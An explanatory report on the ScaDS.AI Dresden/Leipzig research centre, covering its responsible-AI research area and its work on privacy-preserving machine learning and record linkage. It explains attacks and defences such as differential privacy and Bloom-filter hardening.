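# ScaDS.AI Dresden/Leipzig: research on responsible, trustworthy and explainable AI

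## What is ScaDS.AI, and what does it mean by responsible AI?

ScaDS.AI Dresden/Leipzig, short for Center for Scalable Data Analytics and Artificial Intelligence, is a German research centre for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). TUD Dresden University of Technology and Leipzig University run it jointly with ten non-university research institutions as partners, and the federal government and the state of Saxony fund it. "Responsible AI" is one of its five research areas. Computer scientists in this area work on protecting personal data and explaining the output of AI models, while lawyers, theologians, a political scientist and education researchers study how AI affects people and what the law should require of it.

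The phrase "responsible AI" has no fixed meaning. Companies use it for in-house rules, regulators for legal duties and researchers for a loosely related set of technical problems. The work that ScaDS.AI includes under the term therefore determines what one can fairly expect of its results.

### From big data to a permanent AI centre

The centre began in 2014 as ScaDS, a national centre for big data, meaning data sets too large or too fast-changing for ordinary database software. In 2019 it became an AI centre under the federal government's AI strategy and took its present name. Permanent funding followed in 2022, from what is now the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space and from the Free State of Saxony. Leipzig University Database Group's *Research Report 2022/2023* puts the combined sum at almost 20 million euros a year at the start of this funding. Five of Germany's six AI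 competence centres, including ScaDS.AI, receive permanent funding of this kind.

According to *About us*, the centre currently has more than 200 people. More than 60 of its researchers are principal investigators, the senior staff, mostly professors, who lead its work. The centre plans up to twelve AI professorships across the two universities, and *AI Professorships* lists six as filled, three in each city.

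The two sites have different standing in their universities. In Dresden the centre is a department of the Center for Interdisciplinary Digital Sciences (CIDS), and TU Dresden's *ScaDS.AI Dresden/Leipzig* lists Wolfgang Nagel as director. In Leipzig it belonged to the Faculty of Mathematics and Computer Science until 1 October 2025, when the university set up the Interdisciplinary Data Science Center ScaDS.AI Leipzig as a central institution, open to researchers from every faculty, and moved the Leipzig branch into it. According to Leipzig University, Gerik Scheuermann, who works on visualisation, became managing director and Jens Meiler, who works on drug discovery, became scientific director, both for four years. They took over from Erhard Rahm, the database researcher who co-founded the centre and had headed it in Leipzig from the start. The move out of a computing faculty should help research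 on responsible AI, which needs lawyers and teachers as much as programmers, though one year is too short to tell.

*Research*, the centre's overview, lists five areas: Applied AI and Big Data; AI Algorithms and Methods; Big Data Analytics and Engineering; Architectures, Scalability and Security; and Responsible AI. The last is subtitled "Ethical and Societal Dimensions", but the two sentences under that subtitle mention only technical work, namely new privacy techniques and research on explaining AI decisions. The area's own description is much broader.

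### Four fields

*Responsible AI* describes responsible AI as a goal that no discipline can reach alone, and it divides the work into four fields.

Trustworthy technology is the field closest to ordinary computer science. The centre takes it to mean fairness, security, transparency and explainability. Explainability is how well people can understand why a model gave a particular output. One practical example is DE4L, a logistics project that ran from August 2019 to December 2022. Its partners built a platform for trading delivery companies' information about addresses, such as opening hours or the preferred place to leave a parcel. Rahm's group designed the data flows so that each address got a pseudonymous number, and companies could offer and search for data under that number without revealing the address. The design relies on privacy-preserving record linkage, which matches records across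 databases without disclosing names or other identifying details.

Lawyers and ethicists do most of the research in what the centre calls the trustworthy framework, which covers the legal, ethical and societal aspects of AI. In *Transparency as a Fundamental Principle of Trustworthy AI*, for example, the Dresden law professor Anne Lauber-Rönsberg examines the scope of the duties to inform people under data protection law. Researchers in this area also plan to develop a regulatory framework for training data and to study how AI changes democratic debate and the constitutional conditions for it.

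"Normative involvement", the least self-explanatory of the four names, refers to the idea that engineers make value choices while they seem to be making technical ones. For example, deciding whether a screening model should lean towards missing sick patients or alarming healthy ones is a moral choice. The researchers want to find out where in a design such choices occur, and what ideas developers and users bring to them about what a human being is.

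Hermann Diebel-Fischer, whose background is in theology, works on one part of this. In TU Dresden's *Conditions for operationalization of abstract concepts in ethics*, he asks whether ethics can be measured and answers "Probably." He finds it harder to say whether anyone can make ethical concepts calculable for a computer while keeping them negotiable, open to change and bound up with emotion, as they are between people. For example, a fairness score stays fixed once someone has written it into a program, while the people it affects continue to argue about what is fair.

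Education, finally, covers teaching for different groups and purposes. For schools, the researchers want to know which skills teachers can already pass on, including technical knowledge, practical use and the ability to reflect on one's own role. Erik Marx, who works on computer science teaching in Dresden, has studied students' ideas about AI. In 2023, he and two colleagues reviewed existing studies of how secondary school students picture AI, according to *Publications*, the centre's own list. An interview study of students' misconceptions about machine learning followed in 2024. Marx and Nadine Bergner also designed a university seminar that prepares future computer science teachers for the subject.

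### What the definition leaves out

On 12 June 2025 the centre took part in a public discussion during an AI week of the Graduate Academy Leipzig. Vanessa Kuhfs, who led the discussion, named five ideals of responsible AI. The centre's report on the event, *Responsible AI* (2025), lists them as explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and security. Four of these are the qualities that the centre lists under trustworthy technology. The fifth, robustness, usually means that a system keeps working when its input is unusual or when someone tampers with it. The five ideals are compatible with the centre's four fields, because they describe a good system and the fields describe a research programme. They are not a complete account of responsible AI, since they leave out law, education and value choices in design.

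Neither list includes privacy, which is strange given how much of the area's technical work concerns it. The omission looks more like loose drafting than a decision. The area's description mentions privacy-preserving machine learning and record linkage a few paragraphs before the four fields. Diebel-Fischer and Anika Hannemann, then a privacy researcher at the centre, also appeared on a podcast about AI in universities, in an episode whose title listed "private" alongside "fair", "transparent" and "robust" (*A. Hannemann and H. Diebel-Fischer to guest at the podcast*, 2025).

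Other gaps are harder to explain as a matter of wording. The centre doesn't mention AI's energy use, deliberate misuse, or how people keep control of AI agents that act on their own. Liability for harm could fall under "legal aspects", but the centre doesn't name it. Nor does the centre say how fair or explainable a system has to be, or which quality should take priority when two conflict. The definition lists subjects to study but includes no test for whether a particular piece of software is responsible.

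### Who does the work

Birte Platow, professor of religious education in Dresden, is the area's leading principal investigator. Her ethical work starts from how people perceive AI. In a talk at the Deutsches Museum in Munich in January 2026, she argued that people think AI is purely rational because it runs on data and statistics. She said they overlook their own part in the exchange, above all their imagination and their readiness to form relationships even with machines. The centre summarised the talk in *About the Irrationality in the Relationship Between Humans and AI* (2026).

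Her project with Martin Kutz, from April 2021 to December 2025, studied AI and robots in religious settings as an extreme case. According to *Societal Relevance of AI*, they planned to establish criteria for the skills users need, the world views and intentions of developers, and the properties a machine must have for people to accept it. The only publication listed there is a 2023 book chapter by Kutz, whose title is a question about praying with robots. Whether the criteria also apply to other social settings, such as care homes, was a question for later work.

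*Team*, the area's official list, has nine principal investigators. Four are computer scientists, two are lawyers, two work in theology or religious education and one is a political scientist. Most of them come from outside computing, which supports the claim to be interdisciplinary. The full list has 24 different people, a small part of the centre.

Several groups elsewhere in the centre work on the same questions without being on that list. The table separates the two.

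| Researcher | Post | Work that bears on responsible AI | On the area's team list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birte Platow | Chair of Religious Education, Dresden | Ethics and the perception of AI | Yes, leads the area |
| Erik Buchmann | Chair of Data Privacy and Security, Leipzig, since April 2022 | Data protection and IT security, from legal compliance down to algorithms | Yes, team lead |
| Hermann Diebel-Fischer | Chair of Systematic Theology, Dresden | Whether ethical concepts can become calculable | Yes, team lead |
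| Erhard Rahm | Chair of Databases, Leipzig | Record linkage and other privacy techniques | Yes |
| Sandra Hummel | Junior research group, Dresden | Effects of AI on learners' motivation, self-regulation and results | Yes |
| Claudia Loitsch | Junior research group, Dresden | Conversational agents that coach university students | Yes |
| Alexander Binder | Chair of Multimodal Machine Learning, Leipzig, since May 2025 | Explaining the predictions of AI models | No |
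| Kai Lawonn | Chair of Computer Vision, Leipzig, since April 2026 | Making AI visually understandable, mainly for medicine and the life sciences | No |
| Arthur Fleig | Junior research group, Leipzig | Simulating the loop between a person and an AI system to make such systems more reliable | No |

The junior groups are small. According to *Junior Research Groups*, a leader gets funding and one doctoral position for three years. Diebel-Fischer's entry may be out of date, since by September 2026 he was speaking as a professor at a different institution, the Evangelische Hochschule Dresden.

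The most visible oddity is that Binder, the professor whom the centre hired for explainability, is outside the area, even though explainability is one of the four qualities in the centre's definition. This probably matters less than it seems, because people in the area write papers with people outside it. *Assessing Privacy Policies with AI*, a 2024 paper by Irem Aydin and seven colleagues, has Buchmann, Diebel-Fischer, Lauber-Rönsberg and Platow among its authors, and also Michael Färber, a Dresden professor of software architectures who is not on the area's list. It does mean, though, that the area's team list is a poor guide to the centre's work on trust.

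### Asking the centre's own researchers

CitizenScience.AI, a project that began in 2022, tried to find out whether the people who build AI at the centre share these concerns. TU Dresden's *Gender Equality and Digitalisation* describes it as part of both the centre's equality strategy and the Responsible AI area. Its core topics are gender equality, cultural diversity, participatory justice and sustainability, which is not one of the four fields.

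TU Dresden's *Qualitative study on aspects of research culture* addresses two questions. The first, prompted by a 2023 keynote by Carmen Leicht-Scholten of RWTH Aachen University, is whether AI researchers share her view that citizen participation is the key factor in moving towards sustainable and socially responsible solutions, and whether they see a way to involve the public in research. The second is how far researchers at the centre already reflect on the values in the technology they develop.

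The team wrote an interview guide in 2023 and tested it that December on five members of the centre, who thought aloud as they answered. Between February and April 2024, the team interviewed eight members. It used quotas to include different ranks and research areas, and the eight also differed in gender and nationality. The team analysed the transcripts using circular deconstruction, a method in which researchers take the transcripts apart and reassemble them from different points of view until less obvious meanings emerge.

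That account announces an analysis of the interviews, with the results going back to the Responsible AI area, but includes no findings. Even with findings, eight interviews could show what kinds of view exist at the centre but not how common each one is. The team also regards every open discussion as a possible intervention that may prompt the interviewee to learn. That is a respectable aim for an ethics project, but it can interfere with measuring what colleagues thought beforehand.

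The centre's equality strategy also supports public events. In 2026, TU Dresden's *Pillars & Umbrellas* series, which has the Responsible AI area as a partner, offered reading groups on feminist and disability studies of technology and a workshop where visitors tried image-generating AI on their own likeness. Places were limited, with only ten at the workshop.

### Training researchers

*Resilient AI* (2026) describes a workshop on securing large language models that the centre held in Dresden on 3 and 4 September 2026. Simon Razniewski, Himanshu Beniwal and Diebel-Fischer gave talks, and 17 participants attacked a prepared chatbot and then repaired a deliberately vulnerable system.

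On 27 November, the six German AI competence centres completed a larger effort, a joint certificate course named "Responsible AI". Winter (2026) reports in *German AI Centers Jointly Train Researchers in Responsible AI* that more than 40 doctoral candidates and researchers received the certificate, and the centres plan to repeat the course every year. It took place online on four Fridays in November, with an opening day followed by one day each on governance, on fairness and privacy, and on explainable and ethical AI. *Certificate Course*, the programme from the Berlin centre BIFOLD, shows that the course covered a much wider range of topics than ScaDS.AI's own definition. Eva Schmidt, a philosopher at TU Dortmund, opened the course by arguing that an AI system cannot itself bear moral responsibility, and then discussed how people who rely on AI can keep theirs. Hannemann, who had by then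 moved to the Swiss Centre for Responsible AI, taught a session on the privacy and security risks of AI agents.

ScaDS.AI's contribution came from Lauber-Rönsberg, who taught with Kevin Baum of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). They addressed what to do when the qualities of a responsible system conflict, a question the four fields leave open. Their running example was a program that ranks university applicants, which the European Union's AI Act treats as high-risk. The Act requires good data governance, transparency, accuracy and human oversight. But developers can detect some biases only if they are allowed to process sensitive attributes such as ethnic origin, so privacy conflicts with fairness. Correcting the bias may then reduce accuracy. A human overseer can catch only the errors that the system's design allows people to notice. The Act states each duty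 separately and, as Baum and Lauber-Rönsberg point out, gives little help in reconciling them.

They propose to regulate how developers reach such a decision without prescribing the outcome. They consider a choice justifiable if the people who made it investigated the matter fully, weighed the competing rights proportionately, acted in good faith and documented their reasons so that others can contest them. Such rules do not go out of date with each new model. However, two universities could both follow the procedure and still rank the same applicants differently. A rejected applicant would have written reasons and grounds for appeal, but no assurance that the ranking was fair.

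## How can a model learn from health or location data without exposing people?

Rahm has led the centre's project on this question since April 2020, with Maja Schneider and Lucas Lange as the team. According to the project's page, *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, the aim is to make machine learning usable in sensitive areas such as personal health and location. The team tries to break existing methods of anonymisation, then looks for protection that reduces accuracy as little as possible. Some loss is expected because hiding one person's data also blurs the patterns a model needs to learn, which is known as the privacy-utility trade-off. The page also mentions computing on encrypted data, but the papers listed there are mostly about attacks, random noise and artificial data.

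### Recognising people by their smartwatch data

Companies that share health data usually remove names and other direct identifiers first. In *Slice it up* (2023), Lange, Christen and colleagues tested whether an attacker could still work out whose data it was. They used WESAD, a public dataset of 15 people who each wore a wristband in a laboratory for about 36 minutes as they went through neutral, amused and stressed states. The wristband measured pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement.

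The attacker in this test has the dataset without names and a short recording known to come from the target, for example from a fitness app or an intercepted Bluetooth connection. The attacker compares this recording with each person's data using dynamic time warping, which stretches one signal in time to fit another as closely as possible and then adds up the remaining differences. The attacker then guesses that the target is the person with the smallest total.

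In an early test, the team compared the sample with each person's whole recording and averaged the differences over all sensors. This identified the right person only 29% of the time, against about 7% for random guessing. The pulse signal alone identified all 15 people, but an attacker would have to know to use it. The team then cut every recording into overlapping slices as long as the sample and kept only the best-matching slice. The attacker no longer had to choose a sensor, and 16 seconds of data were enough to identify all 15 people. The same method identified the right person among 10,000 artificial people every time, though it needed samples of about nine minutes. Each search took about two minutes on a single processor core.

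Such perfect scores call for some suspicion, because the team cut each sample out of the same session as the recording it had to match, with a gap of about 16 seconds on either side. The fit of the strap and the room were the same, so the attacker may partly have recognised the session instead of the person. Samples recorded on a different day would be a much better test. One result on real data is also odd. When the target might be missing from the dataset, the attacker did best by accepting only matches with a difference of zero, although two separate stretches of a sensor signal should almost never agree exactly.

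As a defence, the team added random noise to the stored signals. At the noise level they highlight, the attacker's success fell from 100% to 25%, or to 42% if the attacker knew which sensors reveal most. Stress detection also got worse, with its F1-score falling from 0.88 to 0.71. The F1-score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found. The attacker still did slightly better than chance even when there was enough noise to make stress detection useless. The method also doesn't guarantee any limit on an attacker's success, so a cleverer attacker might do better than 25%.

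### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a limit that holds for every attacker. Suppose someone runs the same analysis twice, once with one person's record and once without it. If the analysis contains random noise, its result varies from run to run anyway. Differential privacy requires the two ranges of results to be so similar that an observer can't tell with confidence which dataset was used. In symbols:

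Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the randomised analysis, D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, and S is any set of possible results. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails, and it should be far below one divided by the number of records. Leaving δ aside, the budget has these effects:

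| ε | Largest factor (e^ε) | If a result has a 1% chance without the record, its chance with the record is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | about 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 10 | about 22,000 | almost 100% |

*Assessing the Impact of Image Dataset Features on Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Lange, Heykeroth and Rahm, 2024) uses a common rule of thumb from a guide by Natalia Ponomareva and colleagues. Under this rule, a privacy budget of up to 1 gives strong protection, up to 10 is a realistic compromise, and anything above 10 gives a weak formal guarantee or none.

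### Guessing where someone was

A phone can apply the same idea to its own position by shifting its coordinates by a random amount before it asks a service for nearby restaurants. The guarantee then depends on distance, and for two places d metres apart the factor is e^(ε·d). Even an ε of 0.1 is therefore not strict, because the factor is about 150 for places 50 metres apart and about 22,000 at 100 metres.

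In *Can Knowledge of Demographics and Privacy Parameters Break Location Privacy?*, Schneider, Nanayakkara and colleagues, including Buchmann and Rahm, (2026) examined how well an attacker can undo the shift. They used two datasets. One has 55,650 locations of 7,822 artificial New Yorkers, which the team generated from real people's time-use diaries. The other has the home addresses of about 330,000 registered voters in North Carolina.

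The attacker sees one shifted position and draws a circle around it. The attacker then scores each place in the circle by how likely the noise is to have moved someone from there to the reported position and how likely people are to be there at all, and picks the place with the highest score. The team ran nine versions of the attack, from an attacker who knows nothing to one who knows the type of noise, ε, a map of places, typical daily movements and the target's demographic details.

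At ε = 0.1, which keeps most reported positions within about 50 metres of the true ones, well-informed attackers identified the right place in almost half of cases. In a preliminary run on part of the New York data, they succeeded about 5% of the time at ε = 0.01 and about 87% at ε = 1. Knowing the map and ε helped attackers most, especially together, because ε determines how far they need to search. Demographic details didn't help overall, though students were easier to place at schools and universities on weekdays. People in rural areas were more exposed than people in cities because fewer buildings lie within the search area.

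The New York figures may be too high, because the attacker learned typical movements from the same diaries the team used to generate the artificial people. A real attacker would rarely have data that fit so well. The voter data are real but contain only homes. On the other hand, the attacker saw only one position per person, while a real app may receive hundreds.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that services should not disclose ε. That seems a fragile defence because, as they point out, many services publish their settings to build trust, and some apps have them fixed in the code. Larger shifts protect people even if the attacker knows ε, but make restaurant tips worse. None of these attacks breaks the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy, which limits how much the reported position adds to what the attacker already knows. For example, a shift of 50 metres will not hide a farmhouse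 that is the only building for half a kilometre.

### Training a model with noise

With health data, the usual worry is that the finished model can reveal information about patients, because models partly memorise their training examples. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a patient's X-ray tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If every training image of a certain type came from infected patients, learning that the X-ray was one of them also reveals the patient's diagnosis.

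The centre's defence is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, a training method that Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of records. For each record, compute the gradient, which is the change to the model's parameters that would most quickly reduce the error on that record.
2. Shorten every gradient that is longer than a fixed limit. This is called clipping, and it caps the influence of any one record.
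3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by the batch size.
4. Update the model with this noisy average.
5. Count how much of the privacy budget the step has spent, and stop when the total reaches the chosen ε.

For example, a batch might contain 100 people with one record each, with a clipping limit of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1. This multiplier means that the noise in the sum has a standard deviation equal to the clipping limit. One person can then move the average by at most 0.01, which is also the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the average. If all 100 records push the average in the same direction, they can move it by up to 1, which is 100 times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction.

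Large models are harder to train this way because they have many coordinates, each with its own noise. With a million parameters, the noise forms a vector of length about 10 (0.01 times the square root of a million), while the average gradient can't be longer than 1. Training can still work because the noise points in a new direction at each step and tends to cancel out, but a small dataset allows few steps before the privacy budget is used up. For a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Lange and colleagues needed a noise multiplier of 0.431 to reach ε = 30 and 1.626 to reach ε = 1.

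### What protection costs in accuracy

The project first tested this method at scale on chest X-rays. In *Privacy in Practice*, Lange, Schneider and colleagues (2022) trained models to tell 3,616 images of COVID-19 patients from 5,424 images of people without findings. Many standard designs stopped working altogether once the team added noise. The team improved results by replacing the usual activation function, which shapes the output of each artificial neuron, with one that keeps gradients smaller. Training the model first on public pneumonia X-rays also helped, and used none of the privacy budget.

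Stress detection from the WESAD wristbands was harder still, because there were only 15 people to learn from. In *Generating Synthetic Health Sensor Data for Privacy-Preserving Wearable Stress Detection*, Lange, Wenzlitschke and Rahm (2024) made up for the shortage with artificial data. They used a generative adversarial network, a pair of models in which one produces fake recordings and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones, until the fakes become convincing. Artificial data can still leak personal information, since the generator may memorise real recordings, so the team trained it with differential privacy. They could then produce unlimited recordings and train a stress detector on them without using any more of the privacy budget.

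The table gives the best accuracy at each budget. For comparison, the second column shows the accuracy of a model that always gives the more common answer.

| Task | Always the common answer | No protection | ε = 10 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in X-rays | 60% | 96.8% | 85.5% | 75.2% | 73.0% |
| Stress, private training on real data (earlier work) | 70% | 91.9% | 78.9% | 78.2% | 71.2% |
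| Stress, with artificial data | 70% | 93.0% | 88.1% | 85.5% | 84.2% |

At ε = 1, the X-ray model is wrong for about one image in four, which is too many for a hospital. The stress results look much better, with a large gain over the earlier method. But the stress paper's definition of privacy protects only one data point, and each participant supplied more than 70 overlapping one-minute windows. Privacy budgets add up over a person's records, so if ε = 0.1 holds for one window, the total for that person could be about 7, a much weaker guarantee.

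### Leaving the data on people's phones

Federated learning avoids collecting the data in one place. Each phone or hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to a central server, which averages them. However, an attacker can reconstruct training data from the model or from these changes, which is called a model inversion attack. In 2020, Jonas Geiping and colleagues recovered a training image this way from gradients. Federated learning therefore also needs added noise.

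Normally every participant gets the same privacy budget (ε), so the noise must be high enough for the most cautious one. *Federated Learning With Individualized Privacy Through Client Sampling* (Lange, Borchardt and Rahm, 2025) lets participants have different budgets. The server adds the same noise for everyone but samples participants with larger budgets more often. Before training, an algorithm sets each group's sampling rate so that its budget runs out exactly when training ends. The guarantee covers all the data on a participant's device, not just one record, which is the right unit for protecting people.

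The team simulated this with 420 rounds of training and about 30 participants per round. They gave 54% of participants the strictest budget, 37% a middle one and 9% the loosest, based on an older survey of internet users. The first test used handwritten digits, divided by writer among 3,383 simulated participants, with budgets of 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was 97.0% without protection, 90.7% with the strictest budget for everyone and 93.5% with individual budgets. The corresponding figures were 86.6%, 76.5% and 78.2% for photographs of street numbers, and 44.2%, 16.8% and 25.4% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles that was spread unevenly over 500 participants.

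The method clearly beats one strict budget for everyone, but it doesn't help enough on the harder tasks. For both sets of photographs, the team had to raise the budgets to 10, 20 and 30 because models with budgets of 1 to 3 did no better than guessing. With budgets that high, it is hard to see what difference a participant's choice would make. The formal factor is 22,000 for the most cautious participants and about ten trillion for the most relaxed. Lange and colleagues did not test attacks on these models, so they didn't measure the practical difference either. They acknowledge that such a system would have to explain the risks to people fairly, which may be harder than designing the algorithm.

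### Is a weak guarantee enough if the attacks fail?

Budgets of 10 or 30 are appealing because the formula describes the worst case and real attackers usually achieve less. In the X-ray study, Lange and colleagues ran membership inference attacks and measured the attacker's advantage, which is the share of training images correctly recognised minus the share of other images wrongly taken for training images. An advantage of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect success. The average was 0.23 to 0.25 without protection and still 0.20 to 0.22 at ε = 0.1. They concluded that differential privacy had little practical effect on these attacks and that one could loosen the budget with no practical drawback.

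That conclusion probably rests on a poor measurement. At ε = 0.1, the theory allows an advantage of at most about 0.105, half of what they measured. They suggest that the training errors didn't have the statistical distribution the theory assumes, but the proof in their appendix doesn't depend on that assumption. Their results on handwritten digits are stronger evidence of a measurement problem. Some models had learned nothing and named the right digit about 10% of the time, which is chance, yet the attackers still scored 0.14 to 0.17. The test seems to have shown success even where there was little or nothing to find. They also set δ to 0.0001, only just below one in 9,040, although they say it should be far below.

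The 2024 study of image datasets used a better attack. The attacker trains 32 models on random parts of similar data, learns how confident such models are about images they haven't seen, and checks whether the target model is unusually confident about a particular image. The table shows each model's F1-score, followed by the attacker's success, where 0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Images | No protection | ε = 30 | ε = 1 |
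|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 / 0.54 | 0.98 / 0.50 | 0.95 / 0.50 |
| Clothing | 0.93 / 0.64 | 0.89 / 0.51 | 0.85 / 0.50 |
| Street numbers | 0.89 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.50 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.64 / 0.52 | 0.51 / 0.50 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.92 / 0.64 | 0.85 / 0.53 | 0.79 / 0.51 |

Very little noise provides most of the protection. Unprotected models leaked more when the images were complex or had to be sorted into many categories. For the X-rays, ε = 30 stopped nearly all of the attack and kept the F1-score at 0.85 instead of 0.79. In a screening programme, that difference means missed infections and false alarms. Lange and colleagues recommend private training for sensitive data even with a large privacy budget, and these results make it hard to argue for training without it.

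The case against relying on ε = 30 is that failed attacks are evidence only about the attacks someone tried. In the smartwatch study, a tester who had compared samples only with whole recordings, averaging over all sensors, would have reported a 29% attack success rate. Using the pulse signal alone raised it to 100%, and so did slicing the same recordings. A hospital can't recall a published model when someone finds a similar improvement to an attack. In the X-ray study, Lange and colleagues also warn that future attackers may be better, so they prefer ε = 10 to no guarantee.

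Average results can also hide who is most at risk. When the team made some categories of images rarer than others, the attacker did noticeably better on the rare ones. This difference remained at ε = 30, although the average across all categories hardly changed, and disappeared at ε = 1. In medical data, the rare category may be patients with an unusual disease, who have the most to lose. A hospital using ε = 30 could truthfully tell them that a known attack mostly failed on average, but it could not tell them that they are mathematically protected.

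## How can records of one person be matched without revealing who it is?

Medical studies often need records from more than one hospital. If a patient had a heart operation in Leipzig and a stroke in Dresden, a researcher who wants to know whether the two are connected needs both files. German patients have a permanent health insurance number, but *Mainzelliste* (Tremper, Brenner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the law reserves it for medical care, so researchers can't use it to join the files. They have to rely on quasi-identifiers, details such as name, address and date of birth that together identify a person. These details often contain typing errors, and names and addresses can change when people marry or move house.

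The centre has worked on this problem since 2014, its first year. Rahm leads the project team of Florens Rohde, Victor Christen and Martin Franke. According to the project's page, *Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage*, the method has to hide identities well, avoid false and missed matches, and run fast on large databases. Improving one of these often makes another worse.

### Who sees which data

Franke, Sehili and Rahm (2019), in *PRIMAT*, divide the procedure into three steps:

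1. The hospitals clean their data and turn the quasi-identifiers into codes, using a secret key that only they know. They send the codes, without any medical data, to a separate organisation called the linkage unit.
2. The linkage unit compares the codes. It gives records that seem to belong to the same person the same pseudonym and sends the pseudonyms back.
3. The hospitals attach the pseudonyms to the medical data and send both to the researcher, who joins the records.

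The linkage unit therefore sees only codes, while the researcher sees the diagnoses without names. This works only if the participants don't collude. A linkage unit that got the secret key from one hospital could encode a whole telephone book and look up every patient. Even participants who follow the rules can learn more than intended from the data they receive, according to *Information Leakage in Data Linkage* (2025). For example, a hospital that finds out which of its patients also appear in a psychiatric clinic's database has learned something sensitive without seeing the clinic's files.

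### How the encoding works

Ordinary cryptographic codes don't suit this task because they hide how similar two records are, as well as whose they are. Changing one letter of a name changes about half the bits of its code, according to *Privacy preserving record linkage in the context of a national statistics institute*, so a typing error would make two records of one person look unrelated.

The centre mainly uses Bloom filters, which Rainer Schnell and two colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2009. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. The hospital splits a name into overlapping letter pairs and runs each pair through several hash functions. Each function turns the pair into a position in the row, and the hospital sets the bit there to 1. The same pair always sets the same bits, so similar names give similar rows.

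For example, "peter" has the letter pairs pe, et, te and er, and "pete" has pe, et and te. The Dice similarity of two names is twice the number of pairs they share, divided by the total number of pairs in both. The linkage unit can do the same calculation using set bits instead of letter pairs. The table assumes two hash functions. In its last row, "er" maps to one bit that another pair has already set, which is called a collision.

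| What the comparison counts | "peter" | "pete" | Shared | Dice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2·3/(4+3) = 0.86 |
| Set bits, no collision | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2·6/(8+6) = 0.86 |
| Set bits, one collision | 7 | 6 | 6 | 2·6/(7+6) = 0.92 |

Collisions make names look more alike than they are. If the linkage unit accepted every pair above 0.9 as a match, this one collision would match two names whose letter pairs aren't similar enough. The problem grows as more bits are set. When a quarter of the bits are set in each of two unrelated filters, a bit set in one has a one-in-four chance of also being set in the other, so their similarity is about 0.25 instead of 0. Longer filters have fewer collisions, but collisions also help privacy because they make it harder to tell which letter pair set a bit.

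Mainzelliste, an open-source program that many German medical projects use to manage pseudonyms, matches records using a weighted average over all their details. *Optimization of the Mainzelliste software for fast privacy-preserving record linkage* (Rohde, Franke and colleagues, 2021) gives the weight of a detail as log₂((1 − e)/f), where e is its error rate and f is the average frequency of its values. A last name gets a weight of 15.2, a first name 12.0 and a month of birth only 3.6, since many people share a birth month.

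With these weights, the plain-text records of Peter Schmidt and Pete Schmidt, born on the same day, score 0.96. That is above the threshold of 0.9 that Rohde and colleagues used for one of their datasets, so the records would be matched, probably correctly. Twin sisters named Maria and Marie would score 0.93 and be wrongly matched as one patient. For encoded records, the team raised the threshold to 0.95.

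### Comparing only likely pairs

Comparing every pair of records across two databases of 10,000 records each takes 100 million comparisons, and the number grows with the product of the databases' sizes. Blocking avoids most of these comparisons by grouping records and comparing only those in the same group. The centre's preferred method, locality-sensitive hashing, uses the bits at a few randomly chosen positions of each record's Bloom filter as a key. It makes several such keys for each record and compares two records only if they share at least one key.

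One setting in the Mainzelliste study used nine keys of 24 bits each. If two filters agree in 95% of their positions, they share at least one key about 96% of the time. Two unrelated filters with a quarter of their bits set agree in about 63% of positions, and only about one such pair in 9,000 shares a key. (Both figures treat the positions as independent, which is only roughly true.)

The centre's own open-source toolbox, PRIMAT, includes this kind of blocking. Data owners can use it to clean and encode records, and the linkage unit can use it to match them and choose the best candidate. When Franke and colleagues presented PRIMAT in 2019, they were still planning to let it link more than two databases and add new records without repeating the whole linkage. They criticised Mainzelliste as too slow for large databases and not private enough.

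Two years later the group made Mainzelliste faster. The old version compared every new patient with all the stored ones. In a test with a million artificial records, this took up to 9.5 seconds per patient, or more than a month for the 300,000 patients waiting to be added. Blocking, which skips most of these comparisons, made it almost 500 times faster, so the same job on encoded records would take little more than an hour. Linkage quality stayed about the same.

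Rohde and colleagues also tested whether encoding makes matching less accurate. On about 50,000 real records from a German city's civil register, the program found 98% of the true matches with both plain and encoded names, and more than 99% of the matches it reported were correct in both cases. Handling double names properly had a larger effect than encoding, raising the share of true matches found in encoded records from 92% to 98%. This was an easy test, though, because about 80% of the 565 duplicates were identical in every detail.

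In a test with a million artificial records, 97% of the reported matches were correct when the records were compared in plain text, but only 91% were correct when they were compared as Bloom filters. The other 9% joined the records of two different people, which in a real study would mix up their medical histories. The team expects that using more details per person and longer filters would reduce these errors.

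### How an attacker can decode a Bloom filter

An attacker who obtains the encoded records can start decoding them with a list of common names, without the secret key. If the encoded column contains German surnames, the most frequent filter probably belongs to a very common name such as Müller. If so, Müller's letter pairs can't set any bit that is 0 in this filter. By repeating this with other common names, the attacker gradually works out which pairs set which bits, and can then reconstruct rarer names from their filters. Unusually long names are also easier to identify because they set an unusually large number of bits.

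Researchers respond by changing the encoding, a step they call hardening. Balancing, for example, adds an inverted copy of the filter and shuffles the result, so every filter has the same number of set bits. XOR folding cuts the filter in half and combines the halves bit by bit. Such changes can work well against known attacks. In one set of tests, a frequency attack on filters containing two details correctly identified at most 5% after balancing or folding.

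Hardening can also make matching worse. In salting, the hospital adds a stable detail such as the year of birth to the hash functions, so the same letter pair sets different bits for people born in different years. Frequency counts then reveal much less. But if one hospital enters the wrong year, the patient's two filters no longer look alike, and the linkage unit misses the match.

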